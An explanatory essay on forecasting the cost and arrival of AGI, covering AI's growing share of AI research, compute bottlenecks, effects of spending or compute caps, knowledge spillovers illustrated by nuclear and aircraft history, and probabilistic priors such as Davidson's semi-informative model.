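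### How much of the research AI already does

In 2026 AI became a substantial part of the research input. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says it uses AI assistance in nearly every part of the company, including agents that help train and evaluate future models. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

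AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds the work up. METR cites two self-reported estimates of that effect. In its own survey, AI made users about twice as productive, and in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, about four times as productive. METR and Anthropic both advise great caution about these estimates. Anthropic also found that Mythos led its staff to add eight times as many lines of code, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

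In July 2026, METR measured the contribution of AI agents more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Two leading contributors estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, and METR put the cost at roughly $2,500. METR then gave AI agents the same problem. For the agents it tested, the budget above which a human would achieve more for the same money was between $0 and $3,000.

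GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but stopped finding new ones sooner than people do. METR concludes that agents working alone don't dramatically speed up progress on this problem. Stronger models have appeared since, and people working with agents may do much better than either alone.

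A one-time increase in productivity has a limited effect, even if it is large. If AI permanently doubles every researcher's productivity while research spending keeps growing, then with an r of 1.25, efficiency will eventually be 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times as high as it would have been. If efficiency triples each year, it reaches each later level about nine months sooner. k stays higher only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

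It might do so. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI agent used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so if agents matched expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI could run the equivalent of

10^13 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

compared with the thousands of people at the leading companies today. How much they would speed things up depends on λ, and nobody has observed research on that scale. If λ is 1, going from 2,000 researchers to 20 million makes progress 10,000 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers an equation in which progress grows only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, and then the same increase makes it 2.2 times as fast.

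An AI that can do all AI research is close to being an AGI, so the full feedback loop would mostly lower the cost of AGI after the first one had been built. Partial automation matters more for the cost of the first AGI. The full loop could still lower that cost if AI research turns out to be easier to automate than most other work, as Davidson expects.

### Experiments need chips

Twenty million AI researchers would quickly run into a shortage of chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could greatly accelerate software progress without more hardware. In METR's trials, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. If experiments are 80% of the cost, then even free researchers would lower it by only a fifth. (METR thinks its agents ran more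 experiments than they needed to.)

Ho and Whitfill's figures for a leading company show how much this could matter. Computation for research grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, the number of researchers at 0.85 and algorithmic efficiency at 1.1. If computation gets two-thirds of the weight in the research input and people get one-third, then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95

This is the return when both inputs grow. When only the number of AI researchers grows, the return is a third of that, about 0.3, far below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. The weights are an assumption, though, and they determine most of the result.

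*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can substitute for computation. The two versions of its model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because they reduce the computation each experiment needs but also make the largest runs more powerful, so the experiments have to grow to match.

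The opposing argument is that experiments may not have to grow. Researchers already predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce could improve these predictions, choose its experiments more carefully, or look for improvements that need little testing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Time is a separate constraint, since large training runs can take three months or more regardless of the number of researchers.

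I don't think the published data can settle how research spending changes the rate of decline, because AI companies don't publish enough to show how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

### What a binding limit would do

Suppose a financial crisis, an electricity shortage or a law freezes spending on AI and chip research at today's level. The table shows how far the cost of a fixed result then falls if FLOP per dollar initially grows 49% a year and algorithms initially improve threefold a year. It uses Davidson's returns to research, 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for algorithms, and a λ of 1.

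| Years after the freeze | Time drives progress | Spending drives algorithms only | Spending drives algorithms and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20-fold | 8-fold | 7-fold |
| 5 | 1,800-fold | 60-fold | 44-fold |
| 10 | 3 million-fold | 930-fold | 330-fold |
| Time to fall 1,000-fold | 4.6 years | 10 years | 14 years |

The last delay is much shorter than the 72 years that Wright's law gave when cumulative AI spending explained all progress. In Davidson's model, chip prices respond to a much older and slower-growing stock of research, so a freeze affects them less.

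If computation itself were limited, cheaper chips would no longer help. Suppose a treaty freezes the total FLOP available for AI, including experiments, and the first AGI needs 1,000 times as much computation as the largest permitted run. Only better algorithms can close the gap. If they initially improve threefold a year, the waiting time depends almost entirely on who does the research and what they need to do it.

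| What drives better algorithms | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| Time | 6.3 years |
| A constant amount of human research | 285 years |
| AI researchers, with computation two-thirds of the research input | 47 years |
| AI researchers who need no extra computation | 3.4 years |

The figure of 285 years is not a literal forecast, because the equation ignores useful discoveries from other fields and occasional lucky ideas. The order of the rows is more informative. A limit on computation could be very effective if people do the research or if experiments need many chips, but it could fail within a few years if AI systems do the research and can make progress without many chips for experiments.

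Someone who favours the time-driven curve can point out that exponential declines have continued through wars, recessions and changes of technology, and that some happened without exponential growth in patenting. Knowledge also comes from universities and other industries, which a limit on AI spending wouldn't cover and a fall in AI investment might not affect much.

Defenders of the investment-driven curve reply that most of these records come from periods when research was growing, so they can't show what happens when that growth stops. Bloom and colleagues' evidence supports their view on chips, since it took ever more researchers to keep Moore's law going. The rapid gains in algorithms in recent years came while spending on computation was growing several-fold a year, so they are even weaker evidence that progress would continue without that growth.

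A cap on the size of final training runs would leave companies free to use the same chips for experiments, which could make algorithms improve faster and weaken the cap's effect over time. Extending the cap to experiments would slow that improvement if the investment-driven view is right, but would make no difference to how long the cap remained effective if the time-driven view is right.

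## What later projects can reuse from earlier ones

Research lowers the cost of an AGI project only if that project can use the results. A cost curve that falls for everyone, including companies that have never trained a large model, therefore holds only if what earlier projects learned reaches later ones. Some of it does, through papers, software and staff who change jobs. The rest stays in a rival's private files or its engineers' heads, and a newcomer has to pay to rediscover it.

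### The reusable share

The objection becomes easier to weigh with the cost split into two parts:

cost to a new project = F + (1 − ρ)·K

F is the cost of the final build, meaning the successful training run and the staff and data it needs. K is what earlier projects spent on learning how to build AGI, including failed attempts. ρ (rho) is the share of K that a new project doesn't have to spend again because it can reuse what earlier projects learned. Economists call this free knowledge a spillover.

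If F were $20 billion and K $200 billion (invented numbers), the new project would cost $40 billion at ρ = 0.9 and $120 billion at ρ = 0.5. Each 0.1 increase in ρ would save $20 billion, as much as the final build costs. The threefold difference between the two costs moves the crossing date by about three years if the cost halves every two years and the budget is flat. At the tenfold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues report, it moves the date by only six months.

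The formula describes a project that starts after another project has succeeded. Before the first AGI, other projects have paid for only part of the learning. If they have usefully spent S so far, a newcomer's cost is F + K − ρ·S. The table uses the same invented numbers and leaves out the effect of cheaper chips.

| Useful learning others have paid for | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
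| Nothing | $220 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| $100 billion | $130 billion | $170 billion | $220 billion |
| $150 billion | $85 billion | $145 billion | $220 billion |
| $200 billion (AGI exists) | $40 billion | $120 billion | $220 billion |

If ρ is zero, the newcomer's cost never falls, however much everyone else learns.

A company that did part of the learning itself has an advantage over a newcomer because it keeps nearly all of its own results. Suppose it paid for $60 billion of the $150 billion in the third row. With ρ at 0.5, it needs another $115 billion, while the newcomer needs $145 billion. With ρ at zero, it needs another $160 billion and the newcomer needs $220 billion. Secrecy therefore hurts newcomers more than leaders, and the first AGI will probably come from a leader. The objection is stronger against forecasts in which some outsider can eventually afford AGI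 than against forecasts about the company already in front.

### What AI companies share and what they keep

Papers are the cheapest way for later projects to reuse earlier work. Any developer could adopt the transformer or the Chinchilla correction just by reading about it. Open-source tools also let anyone reuse earlier work. Karpathy's $73 reproduction of GPT-2 relied on improvements from a public project, so ρ is close to 1 for that result.

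Leading developers now publish much less about their best models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data. Epoch AI's table of models lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without estimates of their training compute, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

An open-weight model is more useful to a newcomer than a paper because the newcomer can continue training it without repeating the work that produced it. But the weights don't show how the developer made them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The data recipe may be the most valuable part to withhold, since better data saved more computation than better model designs did in Patel and Han's experiments. A public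 consortium in Switzerland showed that full disclosure is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of its national model.

When staff move to a new project, they bring knowledge that nobody has written down. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and knew how it had trained GPT-3 without relying on a paper. No public figures show how much this knowledge is worth. It probably matters most for judgement, such as knowing which small experiments predict the results of a large run, or when a training run that looks broken will recover.

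A company may need customers to acquire some skills. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that hired the engineers who built such a system could still lack the users.

### How far behind the open models are

If most knowledge stayed inside the leading companies, other developers should fall steadily further behind. Open-weight models provide a rough test, because most of their developers are not the companies with the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in early December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

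The gap is wider on tasks that developers are less likely to have prepared for. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Open models also take longer than average to catch up in hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months by comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

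Even ten months is a short lag. Z.ai is much smaller than OpenAI and could hardly have stayed this close if it had to pay to rediscover everything OpenAI learned. This is decent evidence that ρ is well above zero for followers.

The time later models take to catch up is much weaker evidence about the first AGI. This lag measures time rather than money, and part of the catching up comes from distillation, which needs a stronger model to learn from. Savings in the final run can also be mistaken for reuse. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index, with about an eleventh of the training compute. That is a fall in F, but it doesn't show how much Kimi's developer, Moonshot, spent on experiments or how much of its method it took from others.

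### Copying a bomb from the plans

The best-documented attempts to reuse someone else's expensive secret concern the atomic bomb. A chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), written with Graham Spinardi, examines the role of tacit knowledge in these attempts. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing and have not put into words, and perhaps could not. The usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

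None of the countries with the plans finished faster than the Manhattan Project, though they should have needed far less time if written knowledge were enough.

| Programme | Help with the weapon's design | Start to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | none | 3 years |
| Soviet Union | a detailed diagram and description from a spy | 4 years |
| Britain | more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos | 5 years |
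| France | no sign that it copied an earlier design | 5 years |
| China | shredded but legible Soviet notes | about 9 years |

The British team had helped to build the original and wrote a manual from memory. In 1944 it planned for fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, who were still struggling with practical details. For instance, the explosive charges shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

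These durations don't translate directly into ρ, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, whatever design information it had, and Britain had far less money than the United States. The stolen information did save the Soviet team some effort by giving it the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. If most of a project's money goes on routes that fail, knowing which route works is a large part of K. The practical skill needed to follow that route didn't transfer.

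Materials were not the obstacle for Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents and the national stock of bomb material. But few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests failed embarrassingly, and it had no success until March 1955. This is still mixed evidence for the importance of experience, because Livermore had chosen a different design.

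Unlike a bomb, a neural network doesn't have to be physically manufactured, and a copied program behaves exactly like the original on the same hardware. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that copying a program is much easier than writing it, but re-creating a tacit skill may be as hard as acquiring it the first time. The long delays in manufacturing bombs are therefore weak evidence about AI. Weapons designers are a closer comparison, because by the 1980s they worked largely with software. Their simulation programs ran to as many as a million lines, yet a new designer needed about five years to become useful. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and gave up because it was "too dynamic".

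The chapter acknowledges that the designers had a reason to exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, since many of them wanted to keep testing bombs and a need for practice would justify more tests. It also reports that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had, so tacit knowledge may matter less once a team has experience with an earlier stage.

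Buying equipment can replace some skills. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras that earlier programmes had to build themselves. But Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Iraq still needed time to learn to use them. An AI newcomer can rent almost everything, including chips that come with working software, so it starts from a better position than Iraq did. And if AI agents take over more of the research, more of the skill will be in model weights, which are easy to copy but which companies have strong reasons to guard.

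### Forgetting how to build an aeroplane

A company can also reuse only part of its own past experience. In a 2000 study of Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner, C. Lanier Benkard found that experience faded when it wasn't used, and that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another. As an illustration, a company that lost 4% of its useful experience each month would have 61% left after a year and 38% after two.

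Others doubt that forgetting is the right explanation. A Minneapolis Fed article describes economists who compared production costs before and after strikes for the L-1011 and another airliner, the MD-80. Strikes take the assembly workers away, so costs should jump afterwards if the knowledge depends on those workers' skills. Costs rose slightly around each strike but soon returned to normal. The economists suggest this was because supervisors and managers stayed on and kept the knowledge. On this view, higher costs after a slowdown could come from the disruption itself.

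The two findings are compatible if the main factor is who leaves. An AI company that stopped training large models for two years would still have its code, data and records of past experiments, for which an aircraft factory has no real equivalent. If its senior researchers also stayed, it would probably lose little. If they left for a competitor, the company would lose some of its K, but the competitor's reusable share would rise. Staff movement can therefore lower the cost of AGI for the industry even while it sets one company back. A general collapse in funding would be worse, because the field would lose the skills of people who left it altogether.

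### French reactors that cost more each time

France had nearly ideal conditions for learning from earlier projects. A single state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors of the same basic type under stable rules. Even so, Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, estimates that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after inflation. The early reactors followed a proven American design. Later ones were larger and had more French components. The final series used an entirely French design, which Grubler writes "did not allow any learning spillovers". Its reactors took 126 months to build on average, twice as long as the first six.

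Grubler had to infer the cost of each generation from yearly spending. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, used audited figures published later and found that costs rose by an average of 3.76% a year, compared with the 8.97% implied by Grubler's estimates. They also found that costs fell with experience of the same type of reactor, but not with experience of reactors in general. So ρ seems to have been high within a design and low between designs.

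That result calls for some caution because reactor size, experience and construction time all rose together in France, and an ordinary regression couldn't separate their effects. The learning effect appeared only after the researchers combined these variables statistically. They also found that reactors with better safety records had cost more to build, whereas Grubler thought safety improvements explained little of the increase in cost.

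We can't conclude from reactors that AI will become more expensive, because the two differ in important ways. Workers have to build each reactor on site, and a kilowatt from the last one is worth no more than a kilowatt from the first. A trained model can be copied for almost nothing, and the cost of matching an old model has fallen rapidly. The difference between repeating a design and changing it may still matter for AI. Like EDF, AI developers make their systems larger and change the design with almost every generation, so some of even a leader's expensive experience with its last model may no longer apply.

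### When the method changes

A forecaster who assumes a high ρ usually assumes that AGI will come from continuing current methods. If AGI needs a different method, part of K was spent on dead ends and the reusable share is lower.

Suppose the new method in the invented example also requires $200 billion of learning. If $120 billion of the earlier spending went on lessons that both methods need, and a newcomer can get 90% of those lessons, then ρ is 0.54 and the project costs $112 billion instead of $40 billion. If only $40 billion of that spending went on shared lessons, ρ is 0.18 and the cost is $184 billion.

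However, a company doesn't have to switch methods. If the old method could deliver AGI for $40 billion, nobody would pay $112 billion to use another one. A company would switch only if the new method needed much less learning or the old one didn't work. If the old one didn't work, the $40 billion was never the cost of AGI, and the forecaster got the starting cost wrong as well as ρ.

The usual reply is that chips, data and tools carry over between methods. At Los Alamos, for example, scientists discovered in 1944 that plutonium from reactors would set off a gun-type bomb too early, and they abandoned the design that July. They kept the plutonium, the reactors that made it and most of the nuclear physics, but had to learn how to compress the metal with explosives, which was largely new to them. The new design worked a year later. Most of the investment survived because the plutonium was far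 more expensive than the discarded gun.

The French nuclear programme is another example. France spent more than 100 billion francs (in 1998 money) on nuclear research before 1970, when it dropped its own gas-cooled reactors in favour of American ones. Grubler thinks France could not have carried out the later programme without the knowledge it had built up, even though the earlier spending looks like a huge stranded investment.

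AI has had milder changes of method. When language models moved from the LSTM to the transformer, developers kept their GPUs, their text collections and much of their training software. Later, they added reasoning training to existing models. These examples support the reply, but both changes were within deep learning. The move to deep learning reused less of the earlier work. Companies in the 1980s had built special computers for AI and paid experts to write rules by hand, and neural networks used neither.

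Cheaper chips already lower F, so a forecaster who has included them in the decline rate would count them twice by also using them as a reason for a high ρ. Chips also don't last long. A company that spent billions running experiments on a failed method would own ageing hardware a few years later, and the lasting benefit would be whatever it learned from the experiments.

How much hardware carries over also depends on whether the new method relies on matrix multiplication, as current methods do. If it does, it could use today's AI chips at full speed from the first day, but a method that relied on other operations would lose much of that advantage, and its developers might have to wait several years for suitable chips or pay for their design.

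## Whether enough money could buy AGI at any date

The formula C0·e^(−kt) gives a finite cost for every date, past or future. This implies that a rich enough buyer never has to wait for chips or methods to improve. If an AGI project would cost $10 trillion today and the cost halves every two years, the curve puts the cost in 1932 at about $10^27. Nobody had built an electronic computer by then, so it's hard to see how that money could have bought AGI.

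The assumption that enough money could buy AGI at any date is easier to defend if the project can take decades. A government in 1932 could have paid for decades of research in mathematics, electronics and neuroscience, which might eventually have led to AGI. But the cost curve is only useful if C(t) is the cost of a project that starts around date t and finishes within a few years. The dispute is about whether any sum would be enough to build AGI that quickly.

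### Yampolskiy's case that money is enough

Yampolskiy thinks money has been enough for some time. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, he said, "The better question is, how much until AGI?" He added that anyone who could afford enough computation could build it today, though this would take an insane amount of money, enough to buy all the computing power in the world.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that developers of more capable systems need more resources, but "they don't need to invent anything, in my opinion". He sees no diminishing returns so far, and expects ten times the computation to keep giving better performance. He compares the cost of such a project to that of the Manhattan Project, and worries that regulation would be useless if a desktop computer could do the job five years later. A fall from, say, $80 billion to $8,000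 in five years would mean costs falling 25-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and algorithms together give a fall of only 4.5-fold a year.

In September 2026 the host of The Great Simplification (2026) asked Yampolskiy whether shortages of energy, materials or money might stop AI development first. He answered that AI is so close to human level that it will get there before it reaches those limits, and that the cost of using it is collapsing. He thought the leading companies would get there "probably next year", but explained that he meant the start of a process in which AI improves itself, and that he didn't know how long this would take.

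His evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. More computation also improved the LSTM, the standard language model before 2017. If Gundlach and colleagues' curves hold far beyond their data, an LSTM would need about 10^31 FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10^26. At 2020 prices, that would cost $100 trillion, or roughly a year of world output. So before the transformer, matching the performance of today's language models may have had a finite price that nobody could pay. Performance can also keep improving with computation but approach a limit below the target.

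Nobody could buy all the world's computing power at the current price either. At the AI industry's current pace of about $1 trillion a year, $10 trillion worth of data centres would take about ten years to build, unless the buyer first paid for new chip factories. Windows Central compares Yampolskiy's claim with a plan, attributed to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to spend $7 trillion on 36 chip factories and more data centres. OpenAI denied having immediate plans on that scale, and the reported plan would have taken "many years" even with the $7 trillion.

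### What a crash programme needs

Levin and Maas try to explain why the atomic bomb became something a government could buy at some point between 1932 and 1942. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into parts, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses, and a manager could give each part to a separate team. Levin and Maas call this divisibility the problem's "surface area". They say a field is on the "runway" once its surface area is large enough for a massive project to succeed within several years.

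They base the size of such a project on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, each of which cost about 0.4% of American GDP at its peak. When they wrote in 2020, that share was about $80 billion a year. (Cotra's figure for Apollo implies about twice that share.) Ordinary scientific megaprojects are far cheaper. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion a year.

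Levin and Maas thought a crash programme for AGI would be beyond the means of private companies. That is no longer true. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computation in 2026, and the industry's capital spending is more than 12 times their $80 billion. Whether the field is ready to use the money is harder to judge. They suggest six signs of readiness:

- Researchers can list sub-problems that would add up to AGI if separate teams solved them.
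- They know how performance grows with computation, data and training time.
- Progress depends mainly on things that money can buy in quantity, such as chips, and less on rare insights.
- There are several ways around each likely obstacle, and teams can try them in parallel.
- Experiments give results quickly.
- Well-informed companies and governments behave as if they know how to use much more money.

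In 2020, companies' spending suggested that the field wasn't ready to build AGI. Five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion a year, but no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. Spending now suggests the opposite, but it can mislead, because companies also buy chips to serve customers and investors can be wrong. For example, the American military research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI with a very primitive understanding of what it would take.

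The technical evidence is mixed. Developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but they have no similar way to forecast progress toward AGI. Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties describe what an AGI must be able to do, not the engineering tasks needed to build one. AI development does depend heavily on chips, and researchers can test many ideas cheaply on small models, but the ideas that matter most at large scale need expensive tests.

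Levin and Maas also consider that there may be no runway. Hardware and software might improve for years without producing AGI, until one discovery that costs almost nothing to implement makes existing machines capable of it. The cost would then drop overnight from more than anyone could pay to very little, and budget forecasts would not have helped predict the date. They think this unlikely because comparable achievements, from the atomic bomb to the Human Genome Project, all took large-scale engineering. But they chose those examples from among the largest projects in history, so the sample would almost inevitably show that pattern.

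### Why doubling the budget may not halve the time

Some steps can't begin until others have finished, however many people a project employs. Levin and Maas recall the old saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Suppose a project would take ten years at its current budget, of which four go on steps that must happen in sequence and six on work that extra teams could share. If the budget is M times as large, the project takes

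4 + 6/M years

Doubling the budget reduces the time to seven years, and multiplying it by ten reduces it to 4.6. No budget gets it below four. These figures also assume that the extra teams never duplicate each other's work.

AI projects have to wait for data centres to be built, long training runs to finish, and results that determine what to try next. In a discussion of AI in 2040 published by Epoch AI, one participant expected training compute to grow more slowly than its earlier rate of fivefold a year, partly because data centres take so long to build.

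A project can sometimes spend more to finish sooner by preparing for every possible result. Suppose AGI requires five steps, each with ten candidate methods, only one of which works. Testing a method takes a year and costs $1 billion. A project that tests all ten methods at once, then moves to the next step, finishes in five years for $50 billion. To do the first two steps in the same year, it must test the ten methods for step two with each of the ten methods for step one, so step two takes 100 tests instead of ten. Each further step done in that year multiplies the number of tests by ten.

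| Time allowed | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| 5 years | $50 billion |
| 4 years | $140 billion |
| 3 years | $230 billion |
| 2 years | $1.2 trillion |
| 1 year | $111 trillion |

The first year saved costs $90 billion, while the last costs about as much as the world produces in a year. C(t) is therefore incomplete without a deadline. Two forecasters could disagree about the cost by a factor of a thousand because one allows five years for the project and the other allows only a year.

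Even this example makes the buyer's task too easy, because it assumes that someone can list the candidate methods for step five before anyone has completed step one. Physicists didn't discover nuclear fission until 1938, so in 1932 nobody could have listed the methods for building a fission bomb. In a case like that, no sum of money guarantees success within a few years. Yampolskiy is in effect claiming that AI researchers already have the whole list, or that a larger training run makes it unnecessary.

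### When nobody knows the cost

In practice, nobody knows the cost of AGI even roughly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers problems whose difficulty we can't estimate to within a factor of ten, such as fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in mathematics and machine superintelligence. He assumes that people solve each problem once they have put in a threshold amount of resources, D, and get nothing from their work until then. Roughly, he counts a problem as this uncertain if no tenfold range, such as $100 billion to $1 trillion, has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

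The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose x is $10 billion and y is $100 trillion (invented numbers). The range covers four powers of ten, each with a 25% chance of containing the true cost. Before anyone starts, every doubling of total spending adds

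ln(2) / ln(10,000) = 7.5 percentage points

to the chance of success, whether it goes from $10 billion to $20 billion or from $10 trillion to $20 trillion.

If the money runs out without success, the cost must be higher than the amount spent. The forecaster rules out costs up to that amount and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

| Spent without success | Median estimate of total cost | Chance that the next doubling succeeds | Chance that the next $1 billion succeeds |
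|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 trillion | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| $100 billion | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 0.14% |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | 15% | 0.02% |
| $10 trillion | $32 trillion | 30% | 0.004% |

Each time a doubling of spending fails, the next doubling is more likely to succeed, because fewer possibilities remain. But the next doubling also costs more, so each extra dollar buys a smaller chance of success. An extra dollar also buys less if others are already spending. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies the same formula to work added to what the rest of the world will do anyway. If others will bring total spending to $200 billion, an extra $200 billion is only one more doubling, which raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points.

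The model forecasts dates from spending growth. If total spending to date grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles every nine months, and each year adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. If the total starts at $10 billion and grows by a steady $10 billion a year, the first doubling takes one year and the fifth takes 16. Both calculations assume that projects learn from one another.

The range is a judgement, and the answer depends largely on it. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a baseline of a 10% chance per doubling, which implies a range of about a thousandfold. Cotton-Barratt warns that the even spread fails if part of the job has a known cost, since the total can't be lower than that. It also fails if there is a slow but certain method, since the total then can't be much higher than the cost of that method. Repeating evolution,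 as in Cotra's most expensive hypothesis, might be such a method for AGI.

A forecaster with no idea of the upper limit could use a Pareto distribution, which gives every doubling the same chance of success however many have failed. Cotton-Barratt credits Fallenstein and Mennen with proposing this for general-purpose AI. A commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt answered that the distribution follows from having no information about the scale, but that its shape still has to come from experience with other problems.

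### Counting failed attempts since 1956

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, also starts from near-ignorance. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much time, labour and computation went into it each year, and that nobody has built AGI. He defines AGI as a system that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task for no more than the human would cost, which excludes systems that could be built but would be too expensive to run.

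He begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n failures and no successes, the estimated chance for the next trial is

1 / (n + 2)

With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the 16 years to 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out, the researchers of 1956 should have been 91% confident of AGI within ten years.

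Davidson replaces the 50% with a first-trial probability based on other ambitious technologies and research goals. His central value is 1/300, and the estimate after n failures becomes

1 / (n + 300)

The 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, so they are weak evidence that it is still far away. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

Besides a year, Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far, or as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 for low, central and high first-trial probabilities.

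| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He averages over these versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and gets an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036.

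Defining trials by computation gives the highest central estimate because he expected computation to grow quickly, which produces many trials. A year in which the largest training run quadruples contains 139 trials, while a year without growth contains none. Disagreement over how to define a trial is therefore also disagreement over whether time or investment drives progress. If trials are years, a freeze on AI spending wouldn't slow progress, and a rich buyer couldn't speed it up.

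If trials are increases in computation, a buyer can pay for more of them, which raises the chance of success but never guarantees it. Multiplying the largest training run by ten adds 231 trials at once. If the next trial has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success (an invented number), the tenfold increase has about a 10% chance of producing AGI, and a hundredfold increase about 19%.

### Edison's filaments

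Critics object that modelling attempts as independent trials leaves out accumulated progress. If every trial has the same chance, a failed attempt brings researchers no closer to success. One critic calls this assumption obvious nonsense and the resulting forecasts worthless.

A defender of such models replies with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of plant materials as filaments for a light bulb. Carbonised cotton thread eventually worked, and it would have worked just as well if he had tried it first. His earlier failures helped only by ruling out other materials.

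The critic answers that Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer effort. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands had worked for centuries. In the early 19th century Humphry Davy made a wire glow with electric current, but materials were poor and electrical theory was immature. Other inventors produced dozens of working bulbs before Edison, and the first patent came about 40 years before his. The chance of success rose from zero to near certainty over this period, so a model with a constant chance fits only a short stretch at the end.

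The history supports the critic's view of the long run and the defender's view of the final search. It also illustrates Levin and Maas's point about surface area. In the 1870s, a rich backer could have paid ten workshops to test ten times as many filaments and would probably have had a good bulb sooner, but an ancient Greek king with the same idea would have had nothing to test.

Davidson anticipates the objection, arguing that the trials don't have to be real because the model can be a way of spreading probability over the total time, labour or computation that AGI will take. He also tries a version in which researchers must reach several goals in order. This lowers the chance of success in the early decades but gives a similar figure for 2036, because he makes no assumption about how many goals researchers had reached by 2020.

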